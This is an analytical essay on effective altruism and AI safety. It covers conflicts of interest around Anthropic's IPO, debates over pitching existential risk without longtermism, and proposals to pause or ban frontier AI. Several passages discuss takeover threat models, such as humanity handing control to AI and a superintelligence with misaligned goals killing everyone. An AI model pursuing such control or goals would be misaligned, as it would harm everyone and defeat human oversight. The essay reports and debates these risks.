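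Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, or $112 billion at the sale price, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They would keep $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Faisal cites a TechCrunch estimate that the fund could be worth $80 billion, and that employees' pledges could add $23 billion and the company's matching gifts $53 billion. Some employees have reportedly suggested that they will give to EA organisations.

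Giving the money away removes the motive of personal enrichment, but a donor still has more to give if the share price rises. Anthropic's shares fell 13% on their second day of trading, which cut the value of those promised to the Public Benefit Fund by more than $10 billion. Anyone who hopes to save lives with that money has a reason to want Anthropic to prosper, and a sincere altruist may feel this more strongly than someone who only wants to be richer.

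The same problem affects groups that are supposed to watch the company. Kevin Bass, a hostile critic of Anthropic, alleged in a post on X (Bass 2026) that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds the stake and that its value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argued that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, can't judge Anthropic fairly because it depends on funders whose wealth depends on Anthropic. Bass goes too far in describing METR as on Anthropic's payroll. By his own account the money passes through intermediaries, and a funder doesn't need a favourable report on Anthropic to keep supporting METR. But evaluators should disclose money from such funders, and governments would be wise to pay for some evaluation themselves.

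Anthropic's leaders prefer not to be called effective altruists. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he wasn't one, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and found it a little outdated. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, finds this hard to believe. He points out that Dario was involved with GiveWell from 2008 and that the website for Daniela's wedding to Karnofsky described the couple as "excited about effective altruism". Their views may have changed, but they also had practical reasons to drop the label. Bankman-Fried had disgraced the movement, and by September 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking it by name.

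### Williams's argument and the answers to it

On the day of the share sale, *AI Frontiers* published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), an essay by the writer Connor Williams. Williams argues that effective altruists can't stop the industry because they have too many ties to its companies and too many of them would let AI decide humanity's future. Williams wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. The Center for AI Safety, which has received Open Philanthropy grants, backs the magazine.

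Williams makes two independent charges. The charge about closeness rests on money, jobs and friendships. The other concerns "handover", the belief that humanity should let an extremely powerful AI take ultimate control of its future. In a follow-up, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams describes this belief as mainstream among effective altruists and cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic favours handover. Williams answers that it is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

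The second charge needs better evidence than a critic's estimate. It also covers very different opinions, from those of people who think humanity might choose to hand over some decisions in a century, after solving alignment, to those of people who would accept it in five years.

The movement's defenders have mostly answered a broader criticism. Ten days before the essay appeared, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that it was wrong to equate EA with AI safety, since global health and development had for years received much more money. He also thought that critics sometimes misunderstood EA's ideas because the ideas are a little strange. Others at an EA conference in New York stressed that the movement has no leader and no single view. One of them, the geneticist Nadav Brandes, told eNCA that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the risk from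 AI seriously today.

Robinson is right about the movement as a whole, but a large malaria budget doesn't make its AI specialists any more independent. Moskovitz is a better counterexample. He has more money tied to Anthropic than almost any other effective altruist, even if he can no longer keep it. Yet he publicly asked the company to slow down on the day of its share sale. In September, Anthropic had itself proposed limits on the pace of development. Both facts count against the claim that financial ties silence people, but they don't show that such people could bring themselves to stop the industry, which Williams doubts.

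Former allies have also broken with Anthropic in public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Some of them think its staff have a duty to quit. Anthropic replied that it was keeping to its aim of building AI carefully while succeeding commercially. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often writes about the company, takes a middle position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), arguing that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

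Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then it will be hard to tell how much of that wealth will go to organisations that want Anthropic to stop.

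## 2022: arguing for existential-risk work without effective altruism

By early 2022 longtermism was becoming the best-known part of effective altruism. The FTX Future Fund had just started making grants, MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, and people recruiting for AI safety often began by explaining why distant generations matter. Some of those already working on AI safety thought this was a mistake, because if AI might kill everyone within a few decades, people have reason enough to prevent it without a theory about the distant future.

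Neel Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, reduced the case for existential-risk work to two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological risks such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He thought anyone who accepts either claim has enough reason to consider working on the problem. Nanda, who had recently joined Anthropic, put his own estimate for AI at 10% to 20%. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, gave priority to people alive now and didn't really call himself a longtermist, but he thought these views made almost no difference to what he should do.

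His reasoning was partly tactical. Both claims sound strange to most people, and each extra premise makes a recruiter more likely to lose them. He also thought the claims required little moral theory, since people already expect bridges and aeroplanes to fail far less than once in a thousand times.

Two months later Scott Alexander compared the labels in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He preferred to tell people that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know", without mentioning their remote descendants. He thought that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the near term rarely disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth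 100 million lives. Someone who counts only living people would be indifferent, while a longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that anyone ever faces such a choice.

### MacAskill's reply and Zabel's argument

MacAskill answered Alexander around the time his book came out. He wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on, but he leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he believed. He meant the weaker version, which holds that future generations are *a* key priority, not *the* key priority. He was wary of campaigns that promote a means instead of a goal. For example, people who are told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which kills many more animals for the same amount of meat.

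He thought a campaign about extinction could go wrong in similar ways. People who heard how powerful AI might become could decide a small risk was worth taking for a chance at immortality and try to speed AI up. If progress slowed for ten years, people who had joined out of fear might move on to other things. The campaign could also neglect futures in which humanity survives but someone uses AI to lock in bad values. He thought those futures accounted for much of what could be lost.

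MacAskill cited message tests in which longtermism did about as well as existential risk. Later tests support his opponents. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about 2,100 American adults to rate several such ideas, and longtermism did badly whether people saw the word, a description or both. Among about 1,200 British adults it came last again, while AI safety, pandemic preparedness and reducing global catastrophic risk came top. But respondents only rated short descriptions, none of which included the claim that they and everyone they knew might die. The results are a good reason to avoid the word "longtermism", but they don't show that Nanda's pitch would persuade anyone to change career.

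In June 2023, Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on recruiting longtermists, went further than Nanda and Alexander. She no longer thought a person's views on EA or longtermism decided whether they should work on existential risk. Most people with her priorities had come to them through EA, and she suspected they overrated that route because it had worked on them. She doubted they would start with moral philosophy when recruiting others if they lost their memories and then learned that a catastrophe might be close. Rapid progress in AI and the experience of COVID-19 had also made the danger easier to explain directly.

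Zabel wanted to move a moderate share of recruiting effort while keeping the EA route open for people who liked it. She knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had been drawn in by the danger alone, though this was truer in 2022 than later. She admitted that this was the best evidence against her proposal.

### Counting only people alive today

Nanda did not estimate the cost of reducing the risks. Shulman and Thornley did so for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit methods that the US government already applies to road safety and pollution.

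Shulman and Thornley start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, 3% of an engineered pandemic and 5% of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. That leaves a 17% risk per century, or about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of less than nine billion. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

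They then propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is

lives saved = 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500

value = 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

The 0.055% is 0.1 percentage points multiplied by five-ninths, the share of people who would die. The $7 million is the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life. Economists infer such values from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and benefits only after ten years. They discount the benefit by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion,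 would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the test even if only their benefits are counted.

From these figures one can work out how much a programme would have to reduce the risk to break even for Americans alive today:

| Cost of the programme | Lives at $7 million, 7% discount | Lives at $11.8 million, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.02 points | 0.008 points |
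| $400 billion | 0.08 points | 0.03 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.19 points | 0.08 points |

With the more cautious values, the $400 billion programme has to remove about 4% of the decade's risk. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it has to remove about 42%, which would be difficult. The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest figure because Shulman and Thornley don't derive it. They think it is a low bar, and their best guess is 0.5 points, but they don't derive that number either.

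Most of the money would go toward pandemics. They expect AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion, which would pay for itself if it removed about 1/540 of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for the decade. If he overestimated that risk tenfold, removing 1/54 of the actual risk would be enough. A government could therefore justify funding AI safety research even if the risk were well below Ord's estimate, provided the research reduced it somewhat.

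### A donor has better alternatives

A donor can save lives much more cheaply than a government usually does. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, so a $400 billion programme that did this would cost $80,000 per life. In 2022 GiveWell estimated that its best charities saved a life for about $4,500. To match that, the programme would have to lower the risk by almost 1.8 percentage points, which is nearly all of the risk.

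Smaller projects might do better. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, estimated the cost of saving one present life, or doing equivalent good for animals:

| Cause | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell's charities | $4,500 |

For AI, Lifland assumed that spending $3 billion over 30 years would cut a 10% risk to 9.9%, saving an expected eight million of eight billion people. For biological risk, a published estimate implied a cost of about $104,000 per life saved, and he assumed that the best work was a hundred times more effective. He considered all the figures so rough that he treated the causes as about equal.

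His readers gave reasons to think even this was too generous. One, who had written about the subject for 80,000 Hours, expected the first billion dollars to achieve 10 to 100 times as much as later donations. If so, an extra donation to AI safety would save a life for between $3,750 and $37,500, and bed nets would probably save more lives per dollar. Another pointed out that people alive today will age and die over the century, so a catastrophe in 2090 would kill few of them. On the other hand, work against the worst pandemics also prevents smaller ones, a benefit not included in the table.

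Alexander replied that ordinary people wouldn't consult such a table before choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. He added, though, that his own longtermism came down to a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland answered that a pitch should mention this feeling if it is a substantial part of the reason for caring.

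Nanda is right that people who care only about the living have good reason to want this work done, but Lifland's figures show that they have no clear reason to rank it above every other cause, as many longtermists do. Karnofsky took a position between the two in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He thought the risks from AI were large and neglected enough to deserve attention without appealing to enormous future populations, but he was less sure about working on very small risks.

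### Where the two cases lead to different choices

If only present people count, killing 99% of humanity is almost as bad as killing everyone. To a longtermist the difference is enormous, provided the survivors can recover. Ord, for example, estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century but puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Someone counting only present lives would therefore spend relatively more on preventing nuclear war, while a longtermist would spend more on AI, pandemics and refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone now alive, but Shulman and Thornley suggest that voters might pay for them on moral grounds, and calculate that $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

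The quality of the future also matters more to longtermists. Tom Barnes (2023) pointed out in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* that preventing extinction might secure a future worth only 1% of what was possible. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) Raising that value from 1% to 99% would be worth about a hundred times as much as preventing extinction, but it would do little for people alive today if the improvement came centuries later.

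Lifland's $450 figure also depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts against a human life, and some readers thought he had valued chickens far too low. One of them pointed out that human extinction would end factory farming. Someone who gives great weight to farmed animals and none to future people might therefore see much less benefit in preventing extinction.

The views also differ over how much people today should give up. Ball (2022), in *More Longtermism*, quotes an extreme example from the journalist Matthew Yglesias, in which killing half of humanity would lower the risk of extinction from 0.001% to 0.0001%. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, this kills four billion and saves 72,000 in expectation. Counting Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, it saves 4.5 billion, slightly more than it kills. A longtermist can still refuse on the grounds that murder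 is wrong whatever it achieves.

But that answer doesn't rule out very high taxes. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by strong longtermism would cut pensions and medical care to pay for projects such as underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They think voters would reject this, and that it would add little safety because the best measures already pass the ordinary test. Suppose a pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending civilisation. A measure that halves the first chance lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.5%. A second measure that halves the other chance lowers it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

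Whether people count future generations makes a large difference to how fast they would want AI to be built. About 0.7% of living people die each year, so someone who counts only the living and expects AGI to cure death would accept a year's delay only if it reduced the risk enough to make up for those deaths. At Nanda's minimum risk of 1%, the delay would have to remove about three-quarters of the risk. At his own estimate of 10% to 20%, it would have to remove between 3% and 7% of the risk. A longtermist would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction. For people who count only the living and expect a cure, a 1% risk is enough to justify safety research but not a long pause, and MacAskill's fear that some of them would want to go faster was reasonable.

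### Would the recruits stay?

By late 2023 several organisations had changed their language. Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist community team "GCR Capacity Building", and Giving What We Can began to describe one of its cause areas as reducing global catastrophic risks instead of "creating a better future". Barnes suspected that they were mostly protecting their reputations, and thought it somewhat deceptive to recruit people for one reason while acting on another. He also worried that people who had never learned to compare causes impartially would keep working on existential risk even if it turned out to be the wrong priority. Nanda had conceded in his original post that a movement built on his pitch might miss the next important cause.

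A researcher at Giving What We Can replied that the new name covered donors with different motives. Zabel said she had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022, before FTX collapsed. Another reader, who worked on technical AI safety and was not a longtermist, objected to the assumption that everyone doing the work was secretly a longtermist. But one critic thought Nanda, Alexander and Zabel were the misleading ones, because they warned people about dying while the movement worried mainly about catastrophes with almost no survivors.

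None of them had figures on which recruits stay longest. MacAskill predicted that people would lose interest if AI progress slowed, but progress has sped up since 2022, so his prediction is still untested.

### A separate movement

*Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* (2022), by a co-founder of the effective altruism group at Microsoft, proposed splitting the movement. The co-founder worried about existential risks mainly because they might harm family and friends, and didn't think of this as altruism. The co-founder also thought newcomers who came to a talk about effective charities might feel duped on finding that the movement's attention had moved to AI. Yglesias had noticed the same mismatch between the movement's name and its focus in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), and thought insiders were starting to use only the initials "EA", much as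 AT&T no longer stands for anything.

The proposal offered two remedies. The movement could take a new name and keep effective altruism as one branch, just as Google became a branch of Alphabet. Or people could build a separate movement to prevent extinction, with its own recruits, high salaries and no requirement to care about the far future. It would overlap with effective altruism, as the rationalist community does.

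One reader objected that self-interest is a poor reason to choose this career. Suppose AI risk is 10%, the whole field can remove a tenth of it, and one person does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That person lowers the risk by one in a million, which saves about 7,000 lives in expectation but barely changes their own chance of survival. The proposer replied that appeals to self-interest could still persuade voters and governments to act. Both points are sound, and they suggest that such a movement could win wide public support but would depend on altruists for most of its full-time staff.

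No organised movement against existential risk in general has formed since. AI safety has come closest, because MIRI and the Future of Life Institute campaign on AI without asking supporters to accept EA's principles, and many people in the field no longer identify with EA. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) reports that some people heavily involved in AI safety regard EA as a "legacy movement" that will fade away. But AI safety and EA still share donors, including Moskovitz and Tuna.

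## 2023 to 2025: a pause, a ban or conditional commitments

For about twenty years after Yudkowsky changed his mind, people who feared AGI tried to make it safe or went to work for the companies building it, and very few tried to slow it down. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought this was odd. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grace (2022) described people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. When that proved too hard, they still dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one, because coordinating so many people seemed unrealistic.

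Grace tentatively guessed that some attempts to slow AI down would be worthwhile. Her main complaint was that people rejected the idea without thinking about it.

### The case against trying, and Grace's answers

Scott Alexander had recently listed the usual reasons against trying to slow AI. Pressure from the AI safety community would mostly slow American companies and the more careful ones, so somebody worse would win the race. A worldwide agreement looked hopeless. The community also had friends inside the AI companies, whose goodwill it needed.

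Grace also argued that people hold back valuable technologies all the time, though many believed this was impossible. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries have mostly left human cloning alone without signing any agreement with one another. A technology can also be delayed without anyone objecting to it. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould does to bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while some 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness. These examples show that restraint is possible, but none of the technologies had attracted anything like the money that now goes into AI.

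To answer the worry about a race, Grace worked through some simple games. Two players each own ten units of wealth. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that the weapon is an AI, and that if anyone builds it there is a 50% chance that both players lose all they own. A player's expected gain or loss becomes:

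| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 | −6 |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

The best choice is now to copy the rival if p, the chance of disaster, is between 45% and 90%. Building alone yields 9 − 20p, so it is worthwhile only when p is below 45%. If the rival is building anyway, joining in loses 1 + 10p and holding back loses 10, so joining in is better until p reaches 90%. Within this range, both players building and both holding back are stable outcomes, and each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

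Grace made up the numbers, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. Counting extinction as a loss of 100 units instead of ten reduces the lower threshold to about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90%, but only because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger.

She also built a more elaborate model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the risk of doom from an unaligned AGI is only 7%, the rival puts no effort into safety, and a player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race. The player should still put everything into safety, because half of that work also benefits the rival, and losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning with an unsafe machine. That result depends on the rival using the work, which a company that puts no effort into safety might not do.

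Grace thought people pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country is tempted to break. She pointed out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If AI is as dangerous as its critics believe, she argued, good information would produce much of the coordination, and stigma or similar laws in different countries could add more. She had found Uber drivers and a make-up artist easier to convince of the danger than intellectuals on Twitter.

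She objected to calling a campaign for caution a betrayal of friends at AI companies. She argued that researchers have no right to endanger everyone else, and that many of them share the worry. Most people, she added, don't belong to the AI safety community and could campaign without betraying anybody.

Some people told Grace that regulators would understand too little about AI to write good rules. She replied that clumsy rules can still slow AI development. This is her least convincing answer. If a government limits the size of training runs, companies may look harder for methods that need less computing power, which are more difficult to police. A badly aimed rule could therefore leave the world with the same capabilities and less ability to monitor them.

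### Four proposals for stopping

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI company to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Two days later, the institute explained that companies could keep selling existing systems and continue most other research. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

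No leading company paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". The letter was meant to solve that problem, but a company that stopped alone would have lost six months to its rivals, and the institute had no way to make the companies stop together.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article for TIME, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the idea of AI to GPT-4, and he thought making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the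 big computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

Yudkowsky also wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he explained that he meant conventional strikes, which the member countries should carry out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He said they should announce this in advance, because wars often start when one side misjudges what the other will do. He admitted that it would be extraordinary to enforce a treaty against a country that hadn't signed it, and he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

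Some effective altruists were appalled. A commenter on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, the EA Forum's copy of the article, took it as a warning about where crude reasoning from consequences leads. But Yudkowsky's conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who shares his confidence. Someone who thinks a data centre is 90% likely to kill everybody should accept a 10% risk of nuclear war to destroy it, but someone who puts the danger at 1% should not, and would also worry that faulty intelligence might lead to an attack on the wrong building.

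PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in spring 2023, held street protests calling for a pause. It wants a treaty under which an international agency would forbid training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show they are safe. Holly Elmore, who had worked at Rethink Priorities, organised protests in the United States. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled that a protest outside Meta's office drew so many reporters that she could hardly cope, while a later one drew far fewer. The Meta protesters wanted the company to stop what it was doing. The later protest, in San Francisco, was held in solidarity with protesters elsewhere over a summit in Britain, and she thought the press might have found the conflict harder to see.

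The fourth proposal, the responsible scaling policy, came from people who wanted AI companies to agree to it. Under such a policy, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need, and it delays the model if it can't provide those safeguards. Karnofsky developed the idea with the evaluators at METR, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The company sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, was for models that could help someone with modest skills make a biological weapon. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

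| Proposal | What stops | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, or governments if they refuse | Time: six months or more |
| Yudkowsky's shutdown | All large training runs and computer clusters | An alliance of states, by force if necessary | Nothing specified |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | An international agency | Evidence of safety |
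| Scaling policy | One company's next model | The company itself | Adequate safeguards |

The proposals that would stop the most AI development also needed the strongest enforcement, which nobody could offer. A scaling policy was the only one of the four to take effect, because it needed only a company's consent. But a company that decides when to pause and resume is under the same commercial pressure that made people want a pause.

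### The sentence almost everyone could sign

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of the three leading AI companies, also signed, though none of them had signed the March letter.

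They could all sign the sentence because it commits nobody to anything. It doesn't mention how likely extinction is, whether AI development should slow down or who should mitigate the risk. Someone can accept it and conclude that the world needs a ban, or that a careful company needs to win the race. But it did make the worry respectable, and after May 2023 it was much harder to claim that no serious AI researcher believed in the risk.

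### The EA Forum's pause debate

In September 2023 the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, invited a group of writers to debate whether to campaign for a pause. *AI pause will likely backfire*, by Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit AI group EleutherAI, was the most discussed case against one. Belrose thought alignment was going fairly well because researchers can look inside a neural network and adjust it. She also thought they make progress by testing ideas on capable models, which a pause would take away. She warned of a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a pause and AI advances abruptly when it ends. She thought any pause governments could realistically agree on would leave out some countries, which would give the least responsible developers the lead.

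Several people replied that Belrose was attacking a straw man. Almost everyone in the debate who wanted a short halt saw it as a stopgap, during which governments would set up rules that would still apply after training resumed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI preferred a full stop to a pause. But the replies did not answer all of Belrose's points. One of the writers quoted against her had already conceded that progress might partly catch up after a temporary slowdown. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but people would have less time just before it arrived, when time is most useful.

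Another contributor feared instead that a pause might never end. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA fairly soon, and the 2014 American moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended, but other moratoriums have become permanent bans. This writer thought that a permanent ban on AI would probably do more harm than good, and that effective altruists who campaigned for a pause without saying how it should end might cause one. Grace had called the fear of a permanent halt "wild". Governments have not imposed even a short pause since 2023, so campaigners have had more reason to worry about being ignored than about causing a permanent ban.

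Elmore argued that the participants were too attached to private influence. Effective altruists were used to advising officials and taking jobs at AI companies. She wanted them to appeal to the public, who were already uneasy about AI and didn't have to worry about offending friends at OpenAI.

### Karnofsky: a pause if everyone agreed

Karnofsky (2023) gave his own answer a month later in *We're Not Ready*. He began by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if companies soon built sufficiently advanced AI using roughly their existing approach. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would forbid work on more capable general AI, on the algorithms behind it and on the factories that make the chips. Developers could take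 a small step forward once they knew how to do so with negligible risk, and would then stop again. This process might last for decades.

Not everyone shared his views, and he was unsure about the partial pauses that campaigners might get. If only some countries stopped, researchers would move to others. If a law covered large training runs but not chips or algorithms, progress after the ban could be much faster than if there had been no ban. If enforcement relied on honesty, cautious people would leave the field to reckless ones.

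He gave two examples, with little confidence in either, to show which kinds of pause he would support. He would probably welcome an American law, with broad public support, that stopped training runs above the current size until science could put a limit on the risk. He would welcome it even if enforcement was weak at first and chip makers carried on, because it would show other countries that Americans took the danger seriously. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He cared more about whether a pause would last than about its exact terms.

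This was why he favoured scaling policies. People who thought the danger was distant, or manageable, or less important than staying ahead of China could all agree to stop if a test showed something alarming. Governments might later turn the companies' promises into law, and he wrote that the law should almost certainly be stricter than the promises. Paul Christiano was even more hopeful, estimating in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. One reader thought this "wild", because so much depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which no policy can change.

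Some of Karnofsky's readers doubted that a pause was as unpopular as he assumed. One argued that ordinary people could stigmatise AI research until it stopped, without waiting for legislation. Another replied that stopping chip production for ten years would more or less dismantle Nvidia, and that voters would not accept the lost jobs and savings. A third agreed with the first half of the essay and wondered whether Karnofsky's marriage had influenced the second. Karnofsky can't have been a neutral judge of Anthropic, but his fears about partial pauses are reasonable, and people with no stake in the company share them.

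### MIRI gives up on research and turns to the public

MIRI had announced in 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed, and by 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that humanity would probably not survive. In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Later that year the institute adopted the goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It did not expect to succeed, but thought a shutdown was more likely than solving alignment in time.

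The campaign's main product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow an AI rather than design it, and that what it ends up wanting may be only loosely connected to what its makers rewarded in training. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy, but now eat artificial sweeteners that contain none. They think a superintelligence with slightly strange wants would have no use for people, and its makers would not get a second try. They propose that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI be illegal.

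Effective altruists and their allies were divided over the book. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, called the first two-thirds of the book the best explanation of the danger for general readers, and said he would happily recommend it. But he was not convinced by its thesis, and thought the final part, with its policy proposals, was bad enough to skip. MacAskill was harsher, saying he had hoped to see the old arguments revised in light of modern AI and thought they hadn't been. In his view, the book moves from the claim that an AI's goals will be imperfect, which is nearly certain, to the claim that it will try to kill everyone, without the separate argument this needs. Clara Collier complained in *Asterisk* that the book's case relies on AI improving very suddenly, an assumption it barely defends.

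Collier's objection matters most for policy, because a series of short pauses could be enough if developers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. A total ban is the obvious response only if there would be no chance to recover from the first serious failure. The critics mostly accepted that the danger was real, so the book seems to have been better at persuading outsiders to worry than at persuading those already worried to support a ban.

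A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In a survey of American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built.

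Unlike the 2023 statement, this one calls for a specific policy, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. It also would not restrict ordinary AI business, which may explain why people from such different political camps signed it. But nobody knows exactly which training run would produce a superintelligence. A government that wanted to be sure of preventing one would have to halt development at some earlier point, and the signatories didn't have to agree on where.

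### What became of the promises

While campaigners collected signatures, other companies wrote policies like Anthropic's. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Anthropic (2026) credited its own policy with driving real safety work. Its engineers built filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish similar plans.

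Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why having it in writing helped. Blocking such requests reliably involves many departments, whose staff have other priorities and disagree about what is dangerous. A public promise settled the argument, and Karnofsky doubts that the company would have managed to block the requests reliably without it.

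AI companies were already weakening their firmer commitments. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company switched from testing its models every three months to every six in October 2024. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and eight days later it announced that it had reached level 3. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some were good. Testing less often, for example, left staff more time to improve the tests. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

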